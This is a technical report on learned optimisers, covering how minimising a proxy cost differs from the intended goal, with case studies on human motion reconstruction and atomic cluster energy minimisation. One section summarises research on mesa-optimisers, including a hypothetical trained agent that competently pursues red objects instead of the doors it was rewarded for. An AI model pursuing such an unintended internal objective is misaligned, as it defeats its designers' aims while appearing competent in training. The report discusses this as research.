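# Learned optimisers, lower cost and the intended objective

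## What a learned optimiser is, and how a cost differs from a goal

An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the input that minimises a given function. Statisticians use optimisers to fit models to data, chemists to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a group of atoms, and roboticists to choose the torque at each joint. The function is called the cost, or in some fields the loss or energy, and is written f(x), where x is a candidate solution and usually a long list of numbers. For most of the subject's history, people wrote the search rules by hand. Optimisers with hand-written rules, such as gradient descent, Adam and simulated annealing, are called classical. A learned optimiser is a search rule whose parameters come from training on a collection of optimisation problems.

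Most of the hard problems are non-convex. A cost is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex cost, meaning a solution that no small change improves, is also the best solution overall. A non-convex cost can have several local minima, and a search that moves only downhill stops at the first one it reaches, even if a better one lies elsewhere. *Learning to Optimize*, a survey of the field by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), lists non-convex problems among those where a well-trained optimiser can return better solutions than a classical one.

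Let U(x) be the intended loss, which is small when x is what the designers want and large when it is not, whether or not anyone has written it down. Often U takes too much computation to evaluate, or nobody knows how to compute it, so the designers minimise a proxy f instead. The objective f is misspecified if, for some solutions a and b, f(a) is lower than f(b) but U(a) is higher than U(b). Signal processing has a mild, familiar example of a cost that differs from the goal. To recover a sparse signal (one with few non-zero entries) from noisy measurements, engineers often solve LASSO, which minimises the misfit to the measurements plus a penalty on the absolute size of the entries. Chen and colleagues report that learned methods can recover the signal much more faithfully than LASSO, and they add in a footnote that the task is to recover the signal, "not necessarily solving the LASSO minimization".

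### The update rule and how training chooses it

Most optimisers for continuous problems move in steps. Gradient descent takes the gradient ∇f(x(t)), the list of slopes of the cost at the current solution, and steps against it:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α ∇f(x(t))

The step size α is a number that somebody picks. The general rule, in the notation of Chen and colleagues, is

x(t+1) = x(t) − g(z(t); θ)

where z(t) is the information the run has gathered so far, such as all past gradients, and θ stands for the parameters of the rule g. Fix g as α times the latest gradient and the result is gradient descent. Fix it as a weighted sum of all the gradients so far, with the older ones counting for less, and the result is gradient descent with momentum. In a learned optimiser g is usually a neural network and θ its weights. *VeLO* (2022), which concerns learned optimisers for neural networks, puts the contrast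 as a matter of counting: the classical rule has one parameter, the learning rate, and the learned rule has many.

Meta-training is the search for a good θ. It has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop the current rule runs for T steps on a problem drawn from the training set. The outer loop scores that run, adjusts θ so as to improve the score, draws another problem and starts again. The usual score, or meta-objective, is

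L(θ) = average over training problems f of { a(1) f(x(1)) + a(2) f(x(2)) + … + a(T) f(x(T)) }

with fixed weights a(t) that are zero or positive. The parameters θ do not appear on the right-hand side, but every x(t) depends on them. If only the last weight is non-zero, all that counts is where the run ends. If every weight is 1, the run must also come down quickly. *VeLO* lists three ways to adjust θ: backpropagation through the steps of the run, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. *L-SR1* (2025), a much later paper, still starts from an update rule of this form and a sum of the costs along the run.

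Theory guarantees a classical method's performance on a whole class of functions, such as all smooth convex ones, whereas meta-training fits a learned rule to a distribution of problems. Chen and colleagues say that learned rules typically fail on problems from outside that distribution. This narrow fit also gives learned rules their advantage. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, notes that a learned optimiser might do well where gradient descent does badly, because it can use information from the other problems in its training set. A good part of the case for learning concerns speed, however, which is separate from lower cost. In one of Amos's examples, a network predicts the solutions to a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch takes 8 seconds and gives solutions of the same quality.

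### The first learned optimisers

Learned update rules go back at least to 1990, when Yoshua Bengio and co-workers proposed learning simple parametric rules for adjusting a network's weights. The current line of work began with two papers in June 2016.

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. They applied the same small LSTM to each coordinate of x separately, with that coordinate's gradient as input and its update as output. They trained it on random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and, in a second experiment, on the loss of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On both it beat stochastic gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's accelerated gradient, whose learning rates they had tuned for each problem. The digit-trained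 rule still beat these methods when the network had twice as many hidden units, when it had a second hidden layer, and when the run lasted 200 steps, twice as long as in training. It failed when they changed the network's activation function from a sigmoid to a ReLU.

"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" aims for a low cost at the end of the run. But if only the final cost is scored, training gets information only from the last step, so the paper gives every step a weight of 1 and notes that this changes the objective function. The change made training practical, but it also meant that the rule was selected for something slightly different from the original aim.

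*Learning to Optimize* (Li and Malik, 2016) casts the same task as reinforcement learning, in which a policy maps each situation to an action and training favours policies with low total cost. The situation consists of the gradients and changes in cost over the last 25 steps, the action is the next step vector, and the cost of a situation is the value of f at the current point. The policy first learned to imitate gradient descent with momentum, then departed from it as training continued. On logistic regression, a convex problem, the learned rule was faster than the others early on, but the classical method L-BFGS ended at a slightly lower cost. On a non-convex form of regression, the learned rule overtook momentum after about 30 steps. Its advantage was largest on a neural-network classifier with several local minima, where it reached much lower costs than any of the hand-written methods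 tested.

That last result is the earliest direct evidence here that a learned rule can find lower-cost solutions on a non-convex problem, but the evidence is limited. The classifier had two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with only twelve adjustable numbers, and the test problems came from the same random generator as the training problems. Li and Malik also judged every result by the cost and do not discuss whether the lower-cost classifiers labelled new points more accurately.

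### Scoring by cost or by distance to a known solution

Both papers of 2016 trained on the cost that the rule reached. There is another option. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, following Amos, write the two scores side by side. If x̂ is the solution that a run returns and x* a solution already known to be good, they are:

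- objective-based: f(x̂)
- regression-based: ‖x̂ − x*‖², the squared distance between the two

An objective-based score needs no solved examples and works well when a problem has several equally good answers. But training follows the local slope of f, so it can get stuck in local minima, much as a classical optimiser does. A regression-based score carries global information, since x* may lie across a barrier that no local slope reveals, but x* has to be found first. If there are several good answers, a rule trained on distance may be pulled towards all of them at once. Amos also points out that two predictions equally far from x* get the same score even when one has a far higher cost.

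The relation between cost and goal depends heavily on where x* came from. If it came from a slow, thorough minimisation of f, a regression-based score can repair failures of search, but every flaw in f passes into the training data. If x* came from measurement, as when engineers blur a sharp photograph and train an optimiser to restore it, it holds information about U that f may lack. The trained rule can then serve the goal better than an exact minimiser of f would, though it may well end at a higher cost.

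A designer can also combine the two scores. *L-SR1* allows extra supervision terms alongside the summed cost. When the task is to train a neural network, the designer must also choose whether f in the score is the loss on the training data or on the validation data. Sambharya and Stellato stress that the metric used to evaluate an optimiser can differ from f altogether. Calling a learned optimiser "better" can therefore mean at least three things: it reaches a lower f, it gets closer to x*, or it does better on some other metric.

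### Search error and objective error

An optimiser can return a disappointing solution because of a search error or an objective error, and fixing one does not fix the other. A search error means that the optimiser missed a solution with lower cost. An objective error means that it found a low-cost solution that is not what anyone wanted.

| Failure | Where the fault lies | What a better optimiser does |
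|---|---|---|
| Search error | In the search rule, the starting point or the number of steps | Reduces it, by reaching the lower-cost solution |
| Objective error | In the cost | Leaves it in place, or makes it worse by reaching unwanted low-cost solutions more reliably |

A search error and an objective error can occur together, and the search error may then hide the objective error. If a weak optimiser stops early at a solution people happen to like, they can't tell from that solution that lowering the cost further would have produced a bad one.

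A function of one variable is enough to show all of this. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, use the cost

f(w) = (w − 4)(w − 3)w²

with the search starting at w = −1.2, where the cost is about 31.4. Going right from there, the cost falls to 0 at w = 0, which is a local minimum. It then climbs to a barrier of about 8.6 near w = 1.68 and falls again to the global minimum of about −3.12 near w = 3.57.

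Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves from −1.2 to −0.54, then to −0.34, and slowly converges to the local minimum at 0. With a step size of 0.05, the first step crosses the barrier to 2.10, and by the fifth step the run is at 3.57. Choosing between these two step sizes is close to the simplest possible case of meta-training, because θ is a single number. Scoring the runs by final cost favours 0.05, but scoring them by the sum of the costs over the first five steps favours 0.01, at about 7.7 against 11.0, because the run with longer steps spends its first steps high on the far slope. Over ten steps, the sum favours 0.05 again. The length of the training runs and the weights a(t) can therefore determine which minimum the trained rule ends in.

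Metz and colleagues vary momentum in the same way. With low momentum, the search stays at w = 0. With somewhat higher momentum, it crosses the barrier, and with still higher momentum, it swings between the two minima before settling. In long runs, a tiny change in momentum can change which minimum the search ends in, so the final cost can change almost abruptly as θ varies. This is a large part of why learned optimisers are hard to train by following gradients.

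If the designers want w close to 3, their intended loss could be U(w) = (w − 3)². U is 9 at the local minimum, w = 0, and about 0.3 at the global minimum. The disappointing result at w = 0 was a search error, and a better optimiser fixes nearly all of it. If the designers instead want w close to 0.5, so that U(w) = (w − 0.5)², the search error had kept w near the intended value. Moving from the local to the global minimum now raises U from 0.25 to about 9.4.

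The cost, the starting point, both search rules and every cost value along the way are the same in the two versions. The record of f therefore cannot distinguish them, and any test that does must use evidence about U from another source.

Even the favourable version is misspecified by the strict definition, because the designers' ideal solution, w = 3, has a cost of 0, while the global minimum has a cost of −3.12. The run with the longer steps passes through w = 2.74 and w = 3.22, where U is below 0.1. Its last step, to w = 3.57, lowers the cost but raises U to 0.3. This is over-optimisation on a very small scale, because the cost keeps falling after the intended loss has begun to rise. Probably few costs in practical use would count as well specified under the strict definition. The size of the disagreement matters more, as does whether it lies in the region that a strong search reaches.

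### The other meaning of "learned optimiser"

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, "learned optimiser" also has another meaning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser. It keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the search that produced it. Ordinary training, such as gradient descent on a network's weights, is a base optimiser, and the objective it optimises is the base objective. If the trained network itself runs a search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and the objective of its search the mesa-objective.

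Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent competently finds its way to the red objects instead of the doors. The example is hypothetical, and they argue that such systems could arise but don't present one that did. They call the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend outer alignment, and a failure there is an objective error in the sense used above. Inner alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, which has no counterpart in the one-dimensional example.

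"Risks from Learned Optimization" explicitly distinguishes mesa-optimisers from learned optimisers like those of 2016. The 2016 optimisers are trained on the task of optimisation, and the learned rule receives the gradients or values of f from outside at every step. A mesa-optimiser might emerge in training for any task, and nobody gives it an objective.

The two senses are linked because, in both, training selects on results and does not write the aim of the search into the rule. Nothing in the weights of an LSTM optimiser specifies that f should go down. Meta-training kept those weights because runs that used them ended with low f on the training problems. How the rule behaves on other problems has to be tested, and its failure on ReLU networks shows that even a modest change can break it. In that case the rule stopped working, whereas the worry about mesa-optimisers is that a system might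 keep searching well but for the wrong thing. Andrychowicz and colleagues offer no evidence of that.

Some of the cases that follow are learned optimisers in a looser sense. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may place the blocks of a chip one at a time, and a language model may write candidate programs for a separate scorer to rank. Neither computes a step from a gradient of f. They count as learned optimisers because training shaped the part of the search that proposes candidates, although the loop that scores the candidates and keeps the best is often still written by hand.

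## Human motion reconstruction: lower loss and smaller position error

*Transformer-Based Learned Optimization* (Gärtner, Metz and colleagues, 2022) introduces Optimus, a learned optimiser in the strict sense, designed for problems where evaluating the loss even once is slow. Its main application is reconstructing human movement. Given a recording of a person, the optimiser has to find the three-dimensional motion that produced it. Motion-capture laboratories can measure where the person's joints really were, so researchers can score a reconstruction both by the loss that the optimiser minimised and by the distance in millimetres between the reconstructed and real joints. The paper reports both measures for seven versions of the search.

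### How Optimus computes a step

The design follows BFGS, a classical optimiser that takes account of curvature. Plain gradient descent is slow in a long, narrow valley because the slope there points mostly across the valley rather than along it. BFGS multiplies the gradient by a matrix, the preconditioner, which shortens the step in directions where the loss curves sharply and lengthens it where the loss is nearly flat. It builds this matrix during the run from the changes in the gradient between steps.

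Optimus keeps the matrix and replaces the hand-written formulas with neural networks. A small network first takes each coordinate of x separately. Its inputs include the coordinate's value, running averages of its past gradients and the step count, and its outputs are a direction d and a number α that sets the step size:

s(n) = 0.1 · exp(0.1 α(n)) · d(n), for coordinate n

The preconditioner B then mixes the coordinates, and the actual change in x is

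Δx = B s

B starts as the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. At every step, Optimus adds three terms of the form u uᵀ to B, where u is a vector with one entry per coordinate, and divides the result by its norm. A transformer produces the three vectors. Most language models use this type of network to relate the words of a text to one another, and Optimus uses it to relate the coordinates of x. The same trained network therefore works on a problem with any number of coordinates, but B has n² entries for n coordinates, and the computation per step grows accordingly.

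The experiments compare Optimus with other learned optimisers, mainly Adafactor MLP, an earlier one that receives the same inputs but computes each coordinate's step without a preconditioner. A step of Optimus takes about 79 milliseconds, compared with about 4 for an Adafactor MLP with a similar number of parameters. This difference hardly matters on the motion task, where evaluating the loss once takes about four seconds. It would matter in training a neural network, where the loss is quick to compute, and Gärtner, Metz and colleagues say that Optimus may suit that work less well.

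In meta-training, the researchers scored each run by the sum of its costs over 50 steps. Gradients backpropagated through runs this long tend to explode, so the researchers estimated them by randomly perturbing the optimiser's weights and comparing the resulting runs. At test time, roughly speaking, a run ends when the cost no longer falls below its average over the previous five steps.

### Fifteen standard test functions

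Before the motion task, the researchers compared optimisers on 15 standard benchmark functions. They trained Optimus on versions with 2 to 100 dimensions, shifted at random so that it could not memorise the minimum's location. They then tested it on each function at 250, 500 and 1,000 dimensions, for a total of 45 problems. For Adam and for gradient descent with momentum, they tried 100 learning rates on each problem and kept the best.

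On about half of the problems, Optimus took about 10 iterations to reach the value that Adam or BFGS reached in 100. It also often ended at a much lower value. The Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular dips, has a global minimum of 0. In 1,000 dimensions, BFGS stopped at an average of about 33,000, Adam at 20,500 and Optimus at 210. BFGS did better on simple functions such as Sphere, the sum of squares, where it came within a hundred-billionth of the minimum while Optimus stopped at 0.0016.

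The appendix gives the average final value for each problem, and Optimus reaches a lower average than BFGS on 33 of the 45. Perm and Sum of Squares have almost identical results, so they may well be one function entered twice. Counting them as one would make it 30 of 42.

Some of those wins come from speed rather than from avoiding local minima. Every method was limited to 200 iterations. The rotated hyper-ellipsoid is convex, and BFGS solved it almost exactly at 100 dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions, BFGS had only reached a value of about 191,000 by the end, while Optimus had reached 0.0003. BFGS would probably have caught up in a longer run. More iterations would be unlikely to help it much on Rastrigin, Levy and Ackley, which have many local minima. The advantage also does not hold at every size. On the two-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a curved valley, BFGS found the minimum and Optimus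 ended at an average of 35.

Motion reconstruction has a goal other than minimising the cost, unlike a test function, where reaching the minimum is the entire goal and so lower cost is better by definition.

### What the motion loss contains

The loss comes from DiffPhy, a system that Gärtner, Andriluka and colleagues (2022) describe in *Differentiable Dynamics for Articulated 3d Human Motion Reconstruction*. DiffPhy places a simulated body, made of 26 capsules connected by 16 joints, in a physics simulator with gravity and a floor. The optimiser chooses a target angle for every joint at every moment, and a controller turns the gap between the target and the current angle into a torque. The simulator then computes how the body moves from these torques. The simulated body can only move forward by pushing against the ground, whereas an arbitrary sequence of poses may float or slide.

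A neural network first estimates the person's pose in each frame of the video, in two and three dimensions. The loss measures how far the simulated motion differs from these estimates.

| Term | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Root position | 10 | Squared distance between the simulated pelvis and its estimated 3D position |
| Joint angles | 0.1 | Difference between simulated and estimated joint rotations |
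| Image position | 0.01 | Squared distance between the simulated joints, projected into the image, and the joints detected there |
| Joint limits | 0.01 | Rotations outside the normal human range |

The terms have different units, so a larger weight doesn't mean a term matters more. None of the terms contains the person's true position, so the researchers measure accuracy with the mean per-joint position error, the distance between each reconstructed joint and the measured one, averaged over joints and frames. The version used here counts errors in the whole body's location as well as its pose. They also measure foot skate, the share of frames in which a foot moves more than 2 cm while touching the ground.

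Gärtner, Andriluka and colleagues also removed terms from the loss one or two at a time, and the result illustrates a misspecified objective. With all the terms, the reconstructed joints were on average 12.6 pixels from the detected joints in the image and 144.9 mm from their true positions in space. Without the two terms that use 3D estimates, the image error was again 12.6 pixels, but the position error rose to 216.6 mm. A single camera gives little information about depth, so the image term alone does not favour the correct body over one that matches the picture but stands in the wrong place or leans towards the lens.

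### Loss beside error in seven searches

The most useful evidence on Optimus comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a design to see what each contributes. The target poses in the loss came from motion capture measurements. Gärtner, Metz and colleagues trained each version for up to 48 hours and recorded its average loss and position error on the same validation sequences.

| Search | Final loss | Position error (mm) |
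|---|---|---|
| Adafactor MLP, small | 0.811 | 40.6 |
| Adafactor MLP, large | 0.723 | 40.0 |
| Optimus without the preconditioner | 0.721 | 37.3 |
| Optimus with B predicted afresh at each step | 0.675 | 36.5 |
| Optimus | 0.534 | 33.1 |
| Optimus, 50 evaluations | 0.383 | 28.5 |
| Optimus with basin hopping | 0.352 | 25.6 |

The seven rows rank in the same order by loss and by position error, so within this range a search that reached a lower loss always gave a more accurate reconstruction. From the top row to the bottom, the loss falls by 57% and the error by 37%.

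The last three rows use the same trained optimiser and differ only in the amount of search. With its normal stopping rule, Optimus stops after about 30 evaluations of the loss. Running it for 50 lowers both the loss and the position error. Adding basin hopping, a classical method that randomly perturbs the solution and searches again, raises the average to 82 evaluations and lowers both further. The 33.1 mm result therefore included a search error of at least 7.5 mm, and there is no sign of over-optimisation up to this point. It is unknown whether the error would start to rise after several hundred evaluations.

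The loss does not determine the error, though. The large Adafactor MLP and the Optimus without a preconditioner end at almost the same loss, 0.723 and 0.721, but their errors differ by 2.7 mm. Across the whole table, a difference of 0.002 in loss would correspond to less than 0.1 mm of error. A larger reduction in loss can also come with a smaller reduction in error. Going from the small Adafactor MLP to the large one cut the loss by 0.088 and the error by 0.6 mm, whereas basin hopping cut the loss by 0.031 and the error by 2.9 mm.

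One plausible reason is that the joint-angle term counts a given rotation error equally at every joint, although a few degrees at the hip move the whole leg and a few degrees at the wrist move only the hand. Two searches can therefore reach the same loss but differ in position error, depending on which joints have the remaining rotation errors. The 2.7 mm may also be partly noise, since the table gives no spread over repeated training runs. Every entry is an average over sequences, so the matching order does not establish that lower loss meant smaller error for each motion.

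### Walking, and motions the optimiser had not seen

A second experiment with motion capture compares Optimus with BFGS. The researchers trained both learned optimisers only on walking sequences, then tested them on other walking sequences and on different activities.

| Optimiser | Error on walking (mm) | Error on other motions (mm) | Evaluations of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFGS | 38.3 | 24.7 | 71 |
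| Adafactor MLP | 33.0 | 29.3 | 50 |
| Optimus | 24.0 | 25.0 | 50 |

On walking, Optimus's position error was more than a third lower than BFGS's. On other motions it converged faster but was no more accurate, with an error of 25.0 mm against 24.7 mm for BFGS. Adafactor MLP failed to generalise to these other motions, where both its position error and its final loss were higher than BFGS's.

The walking result can be read in two ways, because Gärtner, Metz and colleagues write that Optimus reached a loss "comparable to BFGS" with roughly half the evaluations. The two may have finished at about the same loss, in which case their errors differed by 14.3 mm despite nearly equal losses, a much larger version of the discrepancy in the ablation. Or Optimus may have matched BFGS's loss halfway through and then continued to reduce it, in which case its smaller error follows from its lower loss.

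Motion-capture input also limits what these experiments can prove, because the loss takes its target from recorded poses and the position error is measured against recorded positions from the same movement. The position error is a different function from the loss and weights the joints differently, but it is hardly a held-out measure. The experiments test whether a simulated body can imitate a known motion, and it would be surprising if a lower loss did not help with that.

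### Video, where the loss rests on estimates

When the input is video, the optimiser's 3D target is a neural network's estimate from the images instead of a measured pose, and this estimate is often wrong. Gärtner, Andriluka and colleagues report that on Human3.6M, a large set of laboratory recordings, the network's poses are on average 145.3 mm from the true poses before any physics is applied.

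Optimus and BFGS are about equally accurate on these videos. Optimus has a position error of 138.6 mm after 40 evaluations of the loss, and BFGS has an error of 139.1 mm after 88. When each frame is shifted so that the body is in the right place, BFGS is slightly ahead, at 82.1 mm against 82.8. The image error is 13.2 pixels for both. Both searches improve on the network's estimate by only six or seven millimetres, and both remain over 100 mm worse than the results with motion capture. The two experiments use different test sequences, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of that size must come mostly from the target. Even a perfect search would reproduce the network's depth errors wherever gravity and the other terms in the loss allowed it.

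Better search can still reduce the error on video. On a smaller validation set, Gärtner, Andriluka and colleagues found that plain BFGS got stuck in poor local minima. Adding basin hopping reduced the position error from 160.1 to 144.9 mm and the image error from 15.5 to 12.6 pixels. About 15 mm of the position error thus came from the search, and much more came from the objective. The video tables for Optimus do not report loss, so it is unclear whether Optimus and BFGS tied because they found equally low minima or because differences in loss no longer affected the position error.

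The dance videos come from a different collection, AIST, and Optimus had not trained on dancing. Position error is again nearly equal, at 149.8 mm for Optimus and 150.2 mm for BFGS. Optimus has slightly more foot skate, at 21.5% of frames against 19.6%, a difference of about 34 frames out of 1,800. The extra skating may not be an error, because Gärtner, Andriluka and colleagues think some of the skating on AIST is real, since hip-hop dancers slide their feet. On Human3.6M, where feet mostly don't slide, Optimus produced slightly less skating than BFGS, 6.5% against 7.2%.

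The dance footage includes one clear case where a better score on a proxy accompanies a worse result on the goal. The network's original poses fit the image better than the physics-based reconstruction does, with an error of 10.4 pixels against 12.1, but they are worse by every other measure. Their position error is 155.7 mm, compared with 150.2 mm, and their feet skate in half of all frames.

Position error doesn't fully capture the goal either. Some earlier methods add a "residual force" to the simulation, an artificial force that pushes the body towards the evidence. When Gärtner, Andriluka and colleagues allowed forces of 50 newtons, the position error fell from 144.9 to 140.2 mm and the image error also fell. They still left the force out of DiffPhy because they wanted motion that a real body could produce. Neither the loss nor the average joint error measures whether motion meets that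 requirement, so the researchers had to enforce it through the design of the simulator.

### Newer optimisers trained on the true pose

Optimus learned only from the loss, so it could learn about true positions only through the loss. Newer methods for a related task, fitting a 3D model of the body's surface to a single photograph, train directly on true positions. The fitting loss in that task is mainly the mismatch between the model's projected joints and the joints detected in the image.

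*L-SR1* (2025) reports both image error and position error on 3DPW, a set of outdoor recordings with known poses. Its optimiser, like Optimus, builds a preconditioner from learned vectors. The paper compares it with LGD, an older learned optimiser for the same task. LGD briefly has the lower image error during the first 15 steps, but L-SR1 has the better 3D accuracy. After four steps, with each body aligned to the true one, the position error is 51.7 mm for L-SR1 and 55.9 mm for LGD. For part of the run, then, the optimiser with the lower image error was further from the true pose, which never happens in the ablation of Optimus. This happens because the image term does not capture depth, a weakness the DiffPhy experiment also showed.

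During meta-training, the loss for L-SR1 includes both the image error and the distance from the true joints, pose and body shape. The optimiser can therefore learn which of the many bodies that fit a picture are likely to be right, even though the loss it minimises at test time doesn't measure this. LGD received the same kind of supervision, so supervision alone cannot explain why L-SR1 is more accurate. The paper's best figure, 51.6 mm, slightly understates the error to expect in practice, because it is the lowest error at any step of the run, and someone who didn't know the true pose couldn't identify that step.

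Mandal, Sharma and Galeotti (2026), in *Meta-Learned Adaptive Optimization for Robust Human Mesh Recovery with Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Updates*, separate loss from position error further. Their step rule is mostly a fixed formula, and they train the network that supplies the starting pose. For each training image they run a few steps on the image-based loss, measure how far the resulting body is from the true one, and adjust the network to reduce that distance. On 3DPW their position error is 10.3 mm lower than that of CLIFF, the network they build on, and 3.7 mm lower than that of MetaHMR, an earlier method that also runs the test-time search during training. This gain doesn't show that the search reached a lower loss, because the network was trained mainly to supply starting poses from which a short search ends near the true body.

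## Low-energy arrangements of atoms

At low temperature, a small group of atoms, called a cluster, tends to settle into the arrangement with the least potential energy. Chemists search for this arrangement because many of the cluster's properties depend on it. In this search, x lists the three coordinates of every atom and the cost is the energy. The motion papers reported position error as well as the loss, but Learn2Hop, the learned optimiser for atomic structures described below, has been scored only by energy. Evidence about the goal therefore has to come from other work.

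The usual test case is the Lennard-Jones energy, a simple model of atoms such as argon:

E = sum over all pairs of atoms of ε [ (d₀/d)¹² − 2 (d₀/d)⁶ ]

Here d is the distance between the two atoms. A pair has its lowest energy, −ε, at the distance d₀. At shorter distances the energy rises steeply, and at longer distances the attraction fades. No more than four atoms can all be at distance d₀ from one another, so in any larger cluster some pairs must be at other distances, and many different arrangements are local minima of the total energy. Wales and Doye's *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters* gives 21 minima for nine atoms and estimates around 10⁶⁰ for 147.

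How the minima are connected matters more than how many there are. With 13 atoms, the landscape is a funnel that leads down to an icosahedron, a nearly spherical shape with twenty triangular faces. For most clusters of up to 150 atoms, the lowest-energy structure is built around an icosahedron. The exceptions include 38 atoms, where the best structure is a fragment of an ordinary crystal, and 75 atoms, where it is a decahedron. Random, liquid-like arrangements are more like icosahedral packing than like either of these, so most searches at those sizes end up in the wrong funnel, separated from the right one by a high barrier.

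### Basin hopping

Wales and Doye introduced basin hopping in 1997. They replace the energy at each point x with the energy of the local minimum that a downhill search from x reaches:

Ẽ(x) = the energy after minimising E from x

This turns the landscape into a staircase of flat steps, one for each basin. It removes the slopes between neighbouring minima but keeps the minima at their original energies, so the global minimum stays the same. The search then shifts every atom a little at random, minimises the energy and compares the new minimum with the old one. If the new minimum is lower, the search moves there. If it is higher by ΔE, the search moves there with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), so a higher temperature T makes uphill moves more likely.

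With this method, Wales and Doye found all the lowest structures then known for up to 110 atoms, as well as three new ones. For 38 atoms, four out of five runs of 5,000 hops reached the lowest structure. For 75 atoms, where that structure is a decahedron, only four out of 100 did. The other 96 ended in the lowest icosahedral minimum.

The "global minima" in this field are only the lowest energies found so far. In *New Tetrahedral Global Minimum for the 98-atom Lennard-Jones Cluster*, Leary used a variant of basin hopping to find a structure that was about 0.02ε lower in energy than the accepted one and had a completely different shape.

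### How Learn2Hop moves the atoms

*Learn2Hop* (Merchant, Metz and colleagues, 2021) trained a small two-layer neural network to do the whole search. The network computes the step for each coordinate separately. Its inputs include the gradient, the atom's position and element, and running averages like those Adam uses. Two further inputs proved important. One is the step count, encoded as sine waves with periods from 1 to 10,000 steps. The other is a set of numbers describing how many neighbours the atom has and how close they are, which lets the network move an atom according to its surroundings.

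The meta-objective depends only on the energy at the end of a 50,000-step run. Many earlier learned optimisers were trained on the average energy along the run, which can penalise a run for crossing a barrier, as in the one-dimensional example. Scoring only the last step makes the training signal noisier.

That noise made meta-training difficult. Merchant and colleagues adjusted the weights θ by testing random perturbations, as in the training of Optimus. Most perturbations of a rule that simply goes downhill make it worse, and a few push two atoms so close together that the energy becomes enormous. One remedy was to replace the final energy L(θ + perturbation) with the smaller of that value and L(θ), so that harmful perturbations count as no change and helpful ones keep their full effect. The other was a genetic algorithm, which tries 80 random variants of the network and keeps the best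 if it improves on the current one.

The trained optimiser descends into a basin, then makes a burst of large moves and descends into another, a behaviour nobody programmed. When the researchers held the atoms at the global minimum, where the gradient is zero, the network still produced large moves midway through the run, so the timing depends partly on the step count. Hopping also depends on the starting point. The optimiser behaved much like Adam from points where Adam could have reached the global minimum, and hopped when it started from worse ones.

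An ablation on 75 atoms is evidence that the step count helps. When trained on a shortened schedule without the step-count and neighbour inputs, the genetic version reached a median best energy 2.4 eV below Adam's. Adding the step count widened the gap to 3.6 eV, and adding the neighbour information widened it to 4.4 eV.

### The energies over 150 starts

Merchant and colleagues ran each method from 150 random starting arrangements. The table gives the lowest energy found, in electronvolts, with the average over all 150 runs in brackets. The learned optimiser is the version trained with the genetic algorithm.

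| Problem | Lowest known | Adam | Basin hopping, equal steps | Learned optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennard-Jones, 13 atoms | −44.33 | −44.33 (−40.58) | −44.33 (−43.49) | −44.33 (−44.31) |
| Lennard-Jones, 75 atoms | −397.49 | −390.34 (−380.52) | −392.16 (−381.49) | −396.28 (−390.92) |
| Gold, 55 atoms | −181.89 | −180.94 (−179.94) | −181.89 (−181.38) | −181.89 (−181.61) |
| Silicon, 64 atoms | −277.22 | −260.08 (−256.83) | −261.64 (−259.14) | −264.17 (−261.81) |

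The paper gives Adam's best silicon energy as −60.08, which must be a misprint because the average is −256.83. The table in this report uses −260.08, which is presumably the intended value.

With 13 atoms, every method finds the global minimum at least once, but the learned optimiser finds it in about 140 of the 150 runs and Adam in about 20. With 75 atoms, the learned optimiser's average run ends at a lower energy than Adam's best. The learned optimiser's best run still ends 1.2 eV above the decahedron's energy.

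Silicon is the weakest case. Its lowest-energy structure is a perfect crystal, but from a random start every method ends in a disordered solid. The learned optimiser reaches a disordered solid with lower energy than the others do, but it is still about 13 eV above the crystal.

The comparison with basin hopping is less impressive than it looks. Merchant and colleagues spent 5,000 Adam steps on each descent from a budget of 50,000, so each run had only about ten hops, compared with 5,000 in Wales and Doye's runs. A faster method of descent would have fitted more hops into the same budget. The version tested in "Learn2Hop" also accepted only improvements, whereas the original sometimes accepts a higher energy. The results do show that the learned optimiser makes better use of 50,000 steps than this form of basin hopping, but basin hopping might still find equally low energies in a search of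 ordinary length.

The mixed-metal experiments support this. Merchant and colleagues trained one optimiser on 38-atom clusters of silver and gold and tested it on clusters of palladium and platinum, two metals absent from its training data. It reached lower energies than Adam, and lower energies than basin hopping with the same number of steps. Basin hopping became competitive when given ten times as many steps.

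Transfer between energy formulas works in one direction only. An optimiser trained on Lennard-Jones clusters did almost as well on silicon as one trained on silicon, with average energies of −261.7 and −261.8. On the 75-atom Lennard-Jones cluster, the silicon-trained optimiser averaged −258.3, far worse than Adam's −380.5.

Meta-training took about 30 GPU hours for the Lennard-Jones optimiser and 10 for those trained on metal clusters. A thousand updates, each based on at least 80 runs of 50,000 steps, amount to at least four billion steps. If the alternative is basin hopping with ten times as many steps, the learned optimiser saves 450,000 steps per run, so it needs roughly 9,000 runs to save as many steps as its training used. Training one makes little sense for a single cluster but could make sense for a survey of many alloys, which is why the paper suggests reusing the optimiser across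 pairs of elements.

### What the energy stands for

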